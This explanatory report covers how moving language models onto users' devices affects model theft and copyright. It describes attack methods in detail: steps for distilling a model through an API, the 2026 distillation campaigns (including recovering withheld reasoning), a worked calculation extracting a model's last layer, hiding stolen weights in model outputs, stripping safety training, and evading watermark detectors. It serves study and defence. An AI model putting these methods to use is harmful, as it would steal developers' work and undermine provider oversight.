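# Language Models on Users' Devices: How Local Deployment Changes Model Theft and Model Copyright

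## What does it mean to move a language model from the cloud to a user's device?

A language model is a neural network that continues text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Most people use these models through the cloud. The provider keeps the model on servers it owns or rents, and an app or website sends the user's text there and displays the model's output. Programmers can send requests to the same servers from their own code through an interface called an API.

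Some companies now also install smaller language models on their customers' machines. Google has offered one in its Chrome browser since 2024, and Apple builds them into its operating systems. An on-device model runs on hardware the user controls, so the user has the whole model as a file.

Moving a model to users' devices is a problem for a company that paid to train it and wants to be the only one that has it. A cloud provider can refuse a request or close an account, but these controls don't work on a copy on someone else's disk. NTIA, an agency of the US Commerce Department, notes that developers who publish their models for anyone to download cannot revoke access afterwards. A company that ships a model inside a phone has not published it, but it has much the same problem with any copy that a user manages to extract.

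### Weights, and why the file is the model

A neural network works by arithmetic. The program turns the input into a table of numbers, multiplies it by other tables, applies some simple functions, and repeats this through many layers until it has a probability for each possible next token. The numbers in those other tables are the weights. Training sets them by starting from random values and repeatedly adjusting them so that the network gets a little better at predicting its training text.

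Li, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *TransLinkGuard*, a paper on protecting models from theft, write out one of these multiplications for a transformer, the design behind most current language models:

Q = xW<sub>q</sub>

Here x is the input, with one row per token, and W<sub>q</sub> is a square table of weights. The architecture specifies which tables the model has, their sizes and the order in which the program uses them. Anyone who has x and W<sub>q</sub> can multiply them on any computer and get the same Q as the owner, apart from small rounding differences. The same is true of every other step, so a copy of the weights, together with the architecture, is a working copy of the model. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on openly released AI models, treats weights as central because whoever holds them can reuse and modify the model.

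The file also tends to contain everything else needed to run the model. *SoK*, a survey of security for AI on phones (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), lists the usual contents as the model's structure, the trained weights, the operations to perform, the expected shape of inputs and outputs, and extras such as the vocabulary that maps text to tokens. Developers package these in standard formats, such as Google's .tflite or Apple's .mlmodel, which ordinary software libraries can load.

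Such a file is much more expensive to make than to copy. Apple (2025) trained that year's on-device model on about 14 trillion tokens, but copying the resulting file takes no longer than copying any other file of the same size.

### One request, two routes

When a user asks a cloud-based model to summarize a long email, the app on the user's own phone does little more than send the text to the provider, which can then see the email. The rest happens on servers that the provider controls. They store the model file, do the arithmetic and hold the intermediate values, which are the tables of numbers that pass from one layer to the next. The user sees only the summary and whatever else the provider chooses to send with it.

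*Exploring Apple's On-Device Model* (Simon, 2026) traces requests in unusual detail through a MacBook Pro running the larger of Apple's two on-device models. Here the user owns the hardware at every step.

1. An app hands the text to Apple's programming framework, which passes it to a system service. The app sees what it would see with a cloud API, text in and text out.
2. The service opens sessions with two separate processes. One of them holds two small safety models which, to judge by their names, screen the request.
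3. The other process splits the text into tokens. A small part of the main model picks the "experts" (blocks of weights) that suit the prompt, and a cache fetches them from a 4.95 GB file in flash storage. The user can see the file's name and size, and which parts of it the Mac reads.
4. The Neural Engine, Apple's chip for this kind of arithmetic, does the multiplications. The user can measure the memory and the power that this takes. The intermediate values are now somewhere inside the user's own machine.
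5. The answer goes back to the app after a check on the output.

Apple's licence bars decompiling, disassembling and reverse engineering, so Simon chose to use only tools that come with macOS, and did not open model files, dump memory or turn off the system's protections. The trace is therefore a lower limit on what a Mac's owner can learn. Someone who ignores the licence can try everything Simon left out, at home and for as long as they like. An API customer would have to break into the provider's servers to do the same.

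The file is even easier to find with Chrome. In May 2026, Engadget's *Chrome downloads a 4GB AI file without user consent, researcher alleges* reported finding a file of more than 4 GB named "weights.bin" in Chrome's folder on a Mac. The file belonged to Gemini Nano, Google's family of on-device language models. The reporter deleted the folder, and the file was back several minutes later.

### Why providers ship models anyway

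Google's *Gemini Nano* page for Android developers gives the usual reasons for running a model on the device. The prompt stays on the phone, and AICore, the system service that runs the model, keeps no record of inputs or outputs. Requests avoid a round trip over the network, although speed then depends on the phone's own chip. The features work offline. Inference (running the trained model) also costs the developer less. Part of that cost moves to the user, because a request on a phone uses its owner's processor and battery instead of a server that somebody has to pay for.

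Models that run on users' devices are less capable than their makers' best models. Simon reports that Apple's guide for developers advises against using the on-device model for basic math, code or logical reasoning, and in Simon's own test on math problems it came last of four models. When a task is too hard for the on-device model, an app can use one of Apple's server models instead. This gap in capability limits what a thief can gain by stealing a model from a phone or laptop. The stakes may be higher when a vendor installs a customised model on a business customer's hardware. Li and colleagues consider a similar case, in which a proprietary model tailored to one customer's task runs on a machine that the customer fully controls.

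### How large these models are, and how they fit

Engineers usually give a model's size as its number of parameters, which here means its number of weights. Apple announced its current generation of models in June 2026. The standard on-device model, AFM 3 Core, has 3 billion parameters. The model in Simon's trace, AFM 3 Core Advanced, has 20 billion but uses only 1 to 4 billion at a time, and it requires Apple's more capable chips.

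Google's models are similar in size. Chrome tests the computer's graphics processor and then downloads a version of Gemini Nano with, for example, 2 or 4 billion parameters, according to Google's *Model management in Chrome* (2025). The Android Developers Blog (2026) reported that Gemini Nano had reached more than 140 million Android devices by April 2026. The newest version, Gemini Nano 4, is much less common. Keverenge's *Want Google's smartest Gemini features?* (2026) counted seven supported phones in late August.

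Developers commonly store each of a model's weights in 16 bits, or two bytes, so a 3-billion-parameter model needs about 6 GB, more working memory than a phone can comfortably spare. The standard remedy is quantization, which stores each weight in fewer bits. Sixteen bits can represent 65,536 different values, four bits can represent 16, and two bits only four. Software rounds each weight to one of the available values and keeps a few scaling factors to map those values back to the right range. At two bits per weight, the same 3 billion parameters take up about 0.75 GB.

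Google publishes approximate memory needs for Gemma 4, the family of openly downloadable models on which it based Gemini Nano 4:

| Bits per weight | Gemma 4 E2B | Gemma 4 E4B |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 11.4 GB | 17.9 GB |
| 8 | 5.7 GB | 8.9 GB |
| 4 | 2.9 GB | 4.5 GB |
| Mobile version (mixed) | 1.1 GB | 2.5 GB |

(The "E" stands for "effective". E2B has the equivalent of 2 billion working parameters plus large lookup tables, which is why it needs more memory than its name suggests. The mobile versions go down to two bits in some layers.)

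Rounding a finished model's weights this coarsely can reduce its quality. Quantization-aware training avoids most of the damage by simulating the rounding during training, so that the model learns weights that still work after rounding. Google reports that models trained this way perform nearly identically to the full-precision originals. Apple (2025) compressed most of its 3-billion-parameter model to two bits per weight, then trained a small set of extra weights to recover lost quality. The model's score on MGSM, a test of school mathematics in several languages, fell by about 4.6%, while its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, rose by 1.5%. The larger 2026 model seems to use a similar rate, since its 20 billion parameters fit in a 4.95 GB file, which is about two bits each.

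Someone who copies a model from a device gets the compressed version, not the full-precision weights, which can stay on the provider's servers. But if compression reduces quality as little as Apple and Google report, the copy performs almost as well as the original, and quantization gives the owner very little protection against theft.

### Who the adversary is

Whether a model on a phone is safe from theft depends on who is trying to take it. Security researchers therefore begin with a threat model, a statement of what the adversary wants and what access and resources they have. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, similarly classifies attacks on AI systems by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge.

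The field describes an adversary's access to a model as black-box or white-box. An API customer has black-box access and can only send inputs and see outputs. The owner of a device with an unprotected model on it has white-box access and can also read the architecture, the weights and the intermediate values.

The terms describe access, though, not location. An app that calls Apple's model on a Mac has only black-box access to it, even though the weights are on the same disk. Some cases fall in between. Huang and colleagues distinguish an adversary who obtains the stored model file from one who watches the model while it runs, for example by reading the device's memory. Encrypting the file may stop the first adversary but not the second, because the device has to decrypt the weights to use them.

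Model stealing means obtaining a model's weights, or building a model that does the same job, without the owner's permission. The adversary's version is called the surrogate model. In a fairly typical threat model from Li and colleagues, the adversary wants a surrogate that runs independently and matches the original on the customer's task. The adversary has white-box access to everything that runs on the device's ordinary processors, but cannot see into a trusted execution environment (TEE), a hardware-isolated part of the processor that even the operating system cannot read. The adversary also has some correctly labelled examples of the task, amounting to less than 1% of the original training data.

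The attack has two stages. First the adversary works out the architecture, builds an empty model to match and copies in every readable weight. Then the adversary trains this model on the labelled examples to fill in the missing weights. If every weight is readable, the second stage is unnecessary and the adversary only has to copy a file. If none is, the adversary has only training data and queries, as an API customer would. The performance an adversary can reach this way is the black-box baseline, and Li and colleagues aim to reduce a white-box adversary to that level. Even a perfect defence of this type therefore leaves a model as easy to steal as it would be through an API. The 1% figure is an assumption about how much data the thief has, and a competitor in the same line of business may well have more.

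The second stage of the attack is a form of fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on a smaller set of data. Providers also use fine-tuning. Chrome downloads one base model and, for features such as proofreading, a small add-on set of weights that specialises it. Many proprietary models are fine-tuned versions of a public checkpoint, a set of weights released openly. Gemini Nano 4 is at least similar. 9to5Google's *Google previews Gemini Nano 4 for Android AICore, coming this year* (2026) describes its two versions as derived from Gemma 4 E2B and E4B, which anyone can download. When a model has a public ancestor, the owner's secret is only the difference between the two, so a thief starts with a good part of the work done.

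### Two meanings of "model copyright"

Papers on model theft often discuss protecting a model's "copyright", meaning an owner's claim to control copying and to prove where a copy came from. Li and colleagues similarly write of "intellectual property" and "proof of ownership". These are technical aims that experiments can test, for instance by checking whether a stolen copy fails to run without the owner's approval, or whether a hidden mark in the weights remains after further training.

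Copyright is a legal right that statutes give to people who create original works. Legislators and courts must decide whether a model's weights, which are numbers produced by automated training, count as such a work. Experiments can't settle that question. A company might prove that a rival's model descends from its own and still have no copyright to enforce, or it might hold a valid copyright but be unable to show that anyone copied its model.

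Apple's ban on reverse engineering fits neither sense. It is a licence term that users accept with the software, and it deterred Simon from opening a file on their own Mac.

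## How much of a model can be stolen through an API?

An API customer never receives the weights, but the outputs carry information about them. An adversary can use the outputs to train a surrogate, a different model that behaves similarly, or to calculate some of the weights directly. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes adversaries who want accuracy, meaning a surrogate that performs as well as the original on some set of tasks, from those who want fidelity, meaning a surrogate that gives the same output as the original on every input.

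In practice, distillation sets the baseline for what can be stolen through black-box access, and it aims at accuracy. Attempts at fidelity have recovered no more than the last layer of a large language model, and providers have since made even that harder.

### Distillation, step by step

Distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. An adversary with only an API account would copy a model in roughly this way.

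1. Choose a skill to copy and write many prompts that exercise it. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), a report by the company that makes the Claude models, gives the example of a prompt asking for expert data analysis with complete reasoning. One such prompt looks harmless. Anthropic became suspicious when variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts.
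2. Send the prompts to the teacher and save the answers. The most useful ones include a chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before its final answer, because the student can then learn the method as well as the result.
3. Discard answers that are wrong or badly formatted. A language model can do most of this work too.
4. Train the student on what remains. At each point in a saved answer, the training program looks up the probability that the student gives to the teacher's next token, and adjusts the student's weights to raise it.

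For a prompt x and a saved answer made up of the tokens y<sub>1</sub>, y<sub>2</sub> and so on, step 4 reduces this quantity:

L = −[log p(y<sub>1</sub> | x) + log p(y<sub>2</sub> | x, y<sub>1</sub>) + …]

Here p is the probability the student assigns to each token, given the prompt and the tokens before it. A token with a probability of 0.1 adds about 2.3 to L, and one with a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.1.

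The formula doesn't include the teacher's weights. The student keeps its own architecture and size, and its weights need not resemble the teacher's. It learns to answer like the teacher on the kinds of prompts in the training set, but may behave quite differently on others.

It is less clear how close a student model gets to its teacher. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) summarizes earlier research as finding that models distilled through queries alone typically perform much worse than the teacher. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports significant gains in coding, reasoning and tool use from fewer exchanges than Chinese laboratories had collected, but gives no scores. Both can be true, since a student can improve a lot and still perform much worse than its teacher.

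The student also has to be a fairly good model already. The largest campaign that Anthropic has reported involved 151 million exchanges. If they averaged 1,000 tokens each (a guess, and exchanges in long programming tasks can be far longer), the campaign produced about 150 billion tokens, or about 1% of what Apple used to train its small on-device model. Distillation on this scale can save a company much of the work of teaching a model to reason or write software, but it doesn't replace the original training on trillions of tokens.

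### The campaigns reported in 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million of these exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the companies used proxy services, which open accounts in bulk and spread their customers' requests across them. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

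Alibaba came next. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*, reported that Anthropic had written to US senators about nearly 29 million exchanges between April and June, through 25,000 fake accounts. In September Anthropic published a much larger figure for Alibaba, covering an overlapping period, and named seven laboratories in all. It gave totals for five of them:

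| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges observed |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million |
| Zhipu (also called Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 |

The totals cover different periods, so daily rates are a better measure of how intensive each campaign was. DeepSeek averaged about 860,000 exchanges a day, more than three times Moonshot's rate. Alibaba reached nearly 3 million a day at its peak.

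Not every exchange becomes a training example, either. According to Anthropic, Moonshot secretly forwarded some of its own customers' requests to Claude and presented the answers as those of its Kimi model. It did this almost 300,000 times in one ten-day period and kept at least some of the exchanges for training. Zhipu used most of its traffic to clean up reasoning it had already collected. The two companies without totals in the table are SenseTime, which bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors, and MiniMax, which set up a proxy service through a shell company.

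Much of this effort went into getting Claude's reasoning, which Anthropic tries to withhold. Alibaba added a fixed instruction to each request that made Claude write out its reasoning before the answer. The API returns a reference code in place of the raw reasoning, so Moonshot and DeepSeek saved the code, opened a new session and got Claude to turn it back into text.

Anthropic says it traced the February campaigns through network addresses and request metadata, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Outsiders can't check this evidence. Anthropic also competes with the companies it accuses and supports export controls against China. But OpenAI has made a similar accusation, telling a committee of the US House of Representatives that DeepSeek employees had bypassed its access restrictions to harvest outputs, according to Just Security.

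On September 8, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI made a broader accusation in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They wrote that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai had extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They also called distillation the core of the companies' development strategy, which the volume of tokens alone can't establish. The advisory lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but OpenAI didn't release GPT-5 until August 2025, and Anthropic didn't release Sonnet 4.5 until September.

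China rejected the advisory the next day. A foreign ministry spokesperson urged the US to refrain from "unfounded accusations or smears" and credited China's progress to self-reliance (Chan, 2026, *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*). The commerce ministry argued that distillation is a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, according to the state-run Global Times (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). The ministry had said in July that many US companies distilled Chinese models. Alibaba did not answer the newspaper's request for comment on Anthropic's June letter (Chen and Zhang, 2026, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*).

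The ministry is right about the technique, and its opponents agree. Anthropic says distillation is legitimate and that leading laboratories routinely distill their own models into smaller, cheaper ones. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's chief technology adviser, wrote that it "plays a vital role" in open innovation (Axios, *White House draws new AI line on China*, 2026). The opponents object to covert copying without permission, through accounts that proxy services open with false identities and stolen cards. The Chinese ministries' replies, as the press reported them, don't address these accounts. Breaking a provider's terms of use is also not necessarily theft of a trade secret.

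### Calculating a model's last layer

Carlini and colleagues showed that an API could reveal some of the weights themselves. Their attack uses the last step of a language model. By this point the model has reduced the text so far to a hidden vector, a list of h numbers, where h is the model's width. It then computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary:

z = Wg

Here g is the hidden vector, z is the list of logits, and W is a table of weights with one row per token and h columns. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities.

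The vocabulary is much larger than the width, h. LLaMA 7B, an openly released model from Meta, has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and a width of 4,096, so 4,096 numbers determine all 32,000 logits. Suppose an adversary sends n prompts and makes each resulting list of logits a column of a table Q. Then Q = WH, where W is the weight matrix of the model's final layer and the columns of H are the hidden vectors. The rank of Q is the size of the largest set of columns in which none is a linear combination of the others. It cannot exceed h, and with more than h varied prompts it will almost always equal h.

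A toy model has a vocabulary of 5 and a width of 2, and three prompts produce the hidden vectors (1, 2), (3, 1) and (−1, 3). The adversary sees only the three resulting columns of logits.

| Token | True row of W | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Recovered row |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1 | 3 | −1 | (2.83, 1.73) |
| 2 | (0, 1) | 2 | 1 | 3 | (−1.41, 3.46) |
| 3 | (1, 1) | 3 | 4 | 2 | (1.41, 5.20) |
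| 4 | (2, −1) | 0 | 5 | −5 | (7.07, 0) |
| 5 | (−1, 1) | 1 | −2 | 4 | (−4.24, 1.73) |

The third column of logits is twice the first minus the second, so the third prompt has added no new information. The adversary can detect this with a singular value decomposition, which writes Q as UΣV<sup>T</sup>. The diagonal of Σ holds the singular values, which measure how much the data vary in each independent direction. In this example they are 8.94, 6.71 and 0. Two are nonzero, so the width is 2. With a real model, rounding errors make the leftover values tiny instead of zero, so the adversary looks for a sudden drop in their sizes.

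The same calculation recovers W, up to an unknown transformation. Multiplying Q = UΣV<sup>T</sup> by V gives UΣ = QV = W(HV). The adversary can compute UΣ and drop its zero column, which leaves WG, where G is some invertible h by h matrix. The last column of the toy table lists the rows of WG. They differ from the true rows but keep the same linear relations between tokens. For example, token 3's row is the sum of the rows for tokens 1 and 2 in both versions.

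Logits alone don't determine a model's last-layer weights W. For any invertible matrix G, a model with weights WG and hidden vectors G<sup>−1</sup>g would produce exactly the same logits as one with weights W and hidden vectors g. But many models scale the hidden vector to a fixed length just before the last layer, and *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (Khilar, 2026) explains how an adversary can use this to narrow G down to a rotation or reflection.

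No commercial API that Carlini and colleagues knew of returned every logit. OpenAI's returned log-probabilities for the five most likely tokens, and let customers add a bias to chosen tokens to make them more likely. The researchers used the bias to push four tokens at a time into the top five, alongside a fixed reference token. From each token's log-probability, they subtracted the bias and the reference token's log-probability to get the token's logit relative to the reference. They repeated this across the vocabulary to get relative logits for every token.

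With OpenAI's permission, Carlini and colleagues tried the attack on five of its models, and OpenAI confirmed that they found the correct width each time. Finding the width of the small model ada (1,024) cost $1, and extracting its whole last layer cost $4. For babbage, which is twice as wide, the costs were $2 and $12. Finding the widths of two versions of gpt-3.5-turbo cost $200 and $800. The researchers did not extract those models' last layers, which they estimated would cost $2,000 and $8,000.

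These are low prices for secret weights, but the last layer is a small part of a model. It has about 131 million weights in LLaMA 7B, less than 2% of the total, and makes up about 0.4% of the 65-billion-parameter version. It can't produce text without the rest of the model. It is useful to a competitor mainly because its width hints at the model's overall size.

Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to recover the next layer down, because the functions between layers are not linear. Khilar argues that the obstacle is more basic: some weights can change without affecting the model's output, so more queries can't recover them. In a small artificial network, this was true of 1,792 of the 2,048 weights in one table below the last layer. Khilar leaves open how far this applies to full-size models.

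Google's PaLM-2 was vulnerable too. The researchers told both companies before publishing, and both changed their APIs to stop the attack or make it more expensive. One defence in the paper is to refuse requests that combine a bias with log-probabilities, which makes the attack about ten times as expensive. Removing the bias option would stop the attack, but some customers use the option to control a model's output. Adding random noise to the logits gives partial protection. In Khilar's tests, noise made the recovered weights less accurate but did not hide the width.

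### Stealing the weights from the server

An adversary who wants the full weights of a cloud model has to break into the servers. Brown and colleagues assume an attacker has already done so and can read the unencrypted weights. The attacker can't carry the weights out on a USB stick, so they have to send them over the network. Because the provider inspects outgoing traffic, the attacker hides pieces of the file in ordinary-looking model outputs and collects them through fake customer accounts.

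The time this takes, in days, is

T = M / (r × E × N × s)

where M is the size of the model, r is how many times smaller the attacker can make it, E is the amount of data that each account receives per day, N is the number of accounts and s is the share of that data which can carry hidden content. If the provider has a fixed chance p of noticing each day, the attacker succeeds with probability (1 − p)<sup>T</sup>. Suppose the uncompressed file would take 160 days and p is 1%. The attacker then succeeds about 20% of the time. Making the file 16 times smaller cuts the transfer to 10 days and raises the chance of success to about 90%.

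A thief can compress a model much more than ordinary quantization does, because the thief can repair the damage later and doesn't need the model to run well straight away. Brown and colleagues divided the weights into small groups and replaced each group with the closest entry from a short list of patterns. They then did the same with the remaining error, up to four times. After decompressing the model, they repaired it by fine-tuning.

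Researchers compressed Qwen2-1.5B, an open model from Alibaba, to 1.15 bits per weight, and its score on the MMLU knowledge test fell by only 1.6%. The paper describes this as 16-fold compression, although going from 16 bits to 1.15 is closer to 14-fold. Fine-tuning to repair the compressed model used 1 billion tokens, about 0.01% of the model's original training data. Random weights given the same fine-tuning scored no better than chance, so the model's knowledge had come from the compressed file.

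The paper's main range for compression goes up to 100-fold, which would cut the time needed for a theft from months to days. The evidence for the top of that range is thinner. For Llama-3-70B, the researchers found that the weights changed very little even at 0.1 bits each, a 160-fold reduction, and inferred that such compression may be possible. But they measured the error in the weights, which is not the same as testing the repaired model. Even with this compression, a thief must break in and then make a slow, risky transfer, while the owner of a phone with a model on it needs to do neither.

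### What a provider can do because it runs the gateway

Requests to a cloud model pass through the provider's servers, so the provider can limit how many an account makes, log them and look for patterns. The NSA, CISA and FBI suggest watching for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance, and comparing an account's usage with the price of its subscription. They also want model providers and cloud companies to share what they find, since someone distilling a model may spread requests over several services.

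Bans on individual accounts achieve little when a proxy service can open thousands more. After Anthropic banned nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, Alibaba quickly moved to a second set. Anthropic now tries to identify the organisation behind a group of accounts and act against all the accounts together. It can also require customers it finds suspicious to prove their identity.

Providers can also change what they send back. Claude now gives a summary of its reasoning, which is less useful as training data than the full text. The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend that providers subtly alter the answers they send to suspected distillers. This could harm honest customers whose usage looks unusual, and they would have no way of knowing that their answers were worse.

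Some evidence suggests that such measures work, at least for the model they protect. Anthropic reports that Zhipu gave up trying to distill the cybersecurity skills of Fable, Anthropic's most capable generally available model, after safeguards degraded the results. Zhipu's staff switched to an older Claude model and to another US company's best model because they considered the safeguards there weaker. Safeguards also can't take back answers that have already left the server, including the transcripts that SenseTime bought.

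Still, a provider can fix a weakness in its API for every customer at once. When OpenAI and Google changed their APIs in response to the last-layer attack, their customers could not keep using the old versions. A company can also send an update to a model on a user's laptop, but it can't make someone who has copied the old file install it. That copy will answer as many queries as the laptop can run.

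## What can someone who holds the weights do that an API customer cannot?

Someone who holds a model's weights can run the model, change it or give it away without asking the provider, whereas an API customer who wants a copy has to build one from the model's answers. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026), a policy paper on who should get access to powerful AI, lists what a developer can do while it hosts a model: monitor usage, limit the rate of requests, look for unusual activity, investigate abuse, revoke access, update safeguards and discontinue the model. The developer loses all of these controls over any downloaded copy.

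The right-hand column of this table assumes that the user has a working copy with no protection on it.

| | API access | Local access |
|---|---|---|
| What is visible | Outputs, and sometimes a few probabilities | The architecture, every weight and all the intermediate values |
| What the user can change | The prompt, and whatever settings the provider offers | Anything, including the weights and the software around them |
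| How many queries are possible | As many as the provider allows and the customer pays for | As many as the hardware can run |
| Who can observe misuse | The provider, which handles every request | Usually only the user, unless they publish the model or sell access to it |
| Whether the provider can withdraw access | Yes, by closing the account or retiring the model | Not from a copy that the user has extracted |

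Much of the research on these losses concerns models that developers publish on purpose. Most of it also applies to a copy extracted from a device, although few people have access to such a copy unless the thief puts it online.

### Copying the model exactly and passing it on

Local deployment lets users copy the original model file, which is a new threat. An API customer would have to break into the provider's servers to get that file, but a user who runs the model on their own device already has it.

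OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that training the larger of the two openly released models took 2.1 million chip-hours on Nvidia H100s. The finished model file is about 65 GB, which takes roughly nine minutes to send over a gigabit connection.

Anyone who holds the weights can copy them without loss, so one dishonest or careless user is enough to leak a model. After a model called Miqu appeared online in 2024, Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French company Mistral, confirmed that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early customer had leaked an old Mistral model, according to VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model*. Mistral had given the leaked version a watermark, a hidden mark that identifies a model later, but this did not stop the leak. Although Mistral had also compressed that version, The Decoder's *Unintentional AI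 leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse* reported that Miqu, which Mistral had built on Meta's Llama 2, beat Mistral Medium in some tests.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment guided by more than 100 experts, found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. The Miqu case is consistent with that finding if "theft" means breaking in, because Mistral had given its customer the model.

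### Using the model outside its licence

API customers also break their terms, as the proxy networks that resold access to Claude did, but someone who holds the weights is less likely to get caught. A business might license a model for one office and run it in ten, or an employee might take it to a new job, and neither would send the provider any unusual traffic.

Charging by use becomes difficult for the same reason. *TinyMLOps* (2022), a paper on the practical problems of running machine learning on small devices, points out that a cloud provider can count requests as they arrive. A model on a device may be offline when it answers. The app could sell prepaid bundles of queries and count them itself, but the customer controls the hardware the counter runs on and has a reason to tamper with the count.

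An owner still has some ways to look for misuse. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) suggests monitoring publicly hosted derivatives and sharing warnings across the industry, but acknowledges that these measures leave a gap. *CoreGuard* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2024), a proposal for locking models to a device, dismisses watermarks as protection for on-device models because proof of ownership is little use when nobody is monitoring how the model is used. That is right about a company that uses the model only on its own machines, but it seems too strong for a thief who opens a public website or sells a rival app, since the owner can buy access and test it.

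### Foundational capability stealing

A thief can fine-tune a stolen model, or the part of it they could recover, to use its knowledge and general abilities for a new task. For example, a bank that obtains a legal model might want its general command of language and retrain it to process loan applications. Li and colleagues call this foundational capability stealing. They consider it most serious for specialised models trained on private data, such as BloombergGPT in finance, which have few open alternatives.

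Earlier work on model theft usually gave the adversary about 1% of the original training data. CoreGuard's adversary chooses the task, and will naturally choose one for which they already have plenty of examples, so the researchers gave this adversary the whole training set for the new task. They tested four openly available models, with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, on four tasks. These are the results for the largest, LLaMA3-8B, as percentages of correct answers:

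| Task | Original model, without fine-tuning | Thief with every weight | Thief missing a fifth of the layers | Thief with only the architecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 33.1 | 53.1 | 49.8 | 4.1 |
| Writing database queries | 10.7 | 40.0 | 36.6 | 0.2 |
| Medical questions | 29.0 | 77.0 | 68.0 | 10.5 |
| Reading comprehension | 73.0 | 75.9 | 69.1 | 9.7 |

A thief who had every weight ended up with a better model for each task than the one they stole. When a fifth of the layers were missing, fine-tuning largely made up for the loss. Across all four models, the average score was 51.8% with every weight, 43.8% without a fifth of the layers and 5.4% with the architecture alone.

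CoreGuard uses that last figure as its black-box baseline, so an unprotected model gives the thief 9.58 times the baseline accuracy. This ratio exaggerates what the weights are worth, because the baseline thief starts from an untrained network and has to learn language from the examples for a single task. This thief scored 10.5% on the medical questions, which have three possible answers, so guessing would get about a third of them right. Its model presumably hadn't even learned to answer in the required form. (The original model also scored below a third, so some of the improvement from fine-tuning may be a matter of form too.) A real thief without the weights would fine-tune a public model instead. A stolen model is worth the difference between it and the best free alternative, which the experiment doesn't measure.

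Some providers sell fine-tuning as a service to API customers, and the *International AI Safety Report* gives GPT-5 as an example. The customer supplies the data, but the provider does the training and keeps the resulting model on its own servers. Toh and Jain mention researchers who used such a service to strip the safety training from a closed model, though a provider can detect this and shut the model down. Someone who holds the weights can do the training themselves and keep the resulting model. Toh and Jain also cite a team that undid the safety training of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model for less than $200 of computing.

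### Distillation without a meter

Distillation works through an API, so local access only makes it cheaper and harder to detect. The distiller pays for electricity instead of tokens and doesn't need thousands of fake accounts. According to *TinyMLOps*, the volume of requests might reveal the attack in the cloud, but the same attack on a device would probably go unnoticed. The paper suggests that software on the device could look for suspicious query patterns or slightly distort the answers. None of the frameworks for small devices supported these defenses in 2022, and a device's owner could try to remove them.

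Queries to a model on a phone are unmetered, but the phone's speed still limits their number. Suppose a phone produces 30 tokens per second and an exchange takes 1,000 tokens. Running continuously, the phone would complete about 2,600 exchanges a day and need about 160 years to match the 151 million exchanges that Anthropic attributed to Alibaba. Anyone who wants to distill the model faster has to use many devices, or extract the weights and run them on rented servers.

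The weights also make each query more informative. An API normally returns only the token that the teacher chose at each point in its answer, but someone who can read the teacher's probabilities for the whole vocabulary can train the student to match them all. At each point in the text, the student then minimises

L = −Σ<sub>v</sub> q(v) log p(v)

where q(v) is the probability that the teacher gives to token v, p(v) is the student's, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. If the teacher gives "large" a probability of 0.6 and "big" 0.3, the student learns from a single example that both words fit. Through an API it would see only one of them.

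Someone who already has a model may still want to distill it to get a student with a different architecture, whose weights do not resemble the original's. They may also turn to distillation if the weights are locked but the app still answers questions. Li and colleagues leave this second case out of CoreGuard's aims because the lock is supposed to let authorised users query the model normally, and they treat distillation from those queries as a separate problem. So even a perfect lock on the weights would not stop users from distilling the model with unmetered queries.

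How much this matters depends on how much a student model can learn from its teacher. *From Models to Services* (2026), a survey of security for models sold as cloud services, cites a finding that imitation mostly copies a model's style and rarely its factual knowledge or capabilities. The gains that Anthropic reported from the 2026 campaigns are hard to reconcile with that finding. Either way, a small model on a phone is a worse teacher than the provider's best cloud model.

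### Erasing the marks of origin

Someone who steals a model through an API can already remove some watermarks. A provider may watermark its model's text, for instance by making certain words slightly more frequent, and a model trained on that text can reproduce the pattern. *δ-STEAL* (2025) describes an attack that uses local differential privacy, a method of adding calibrated random noise to data, so that the stolen model evades watermark detectors but remains useful.

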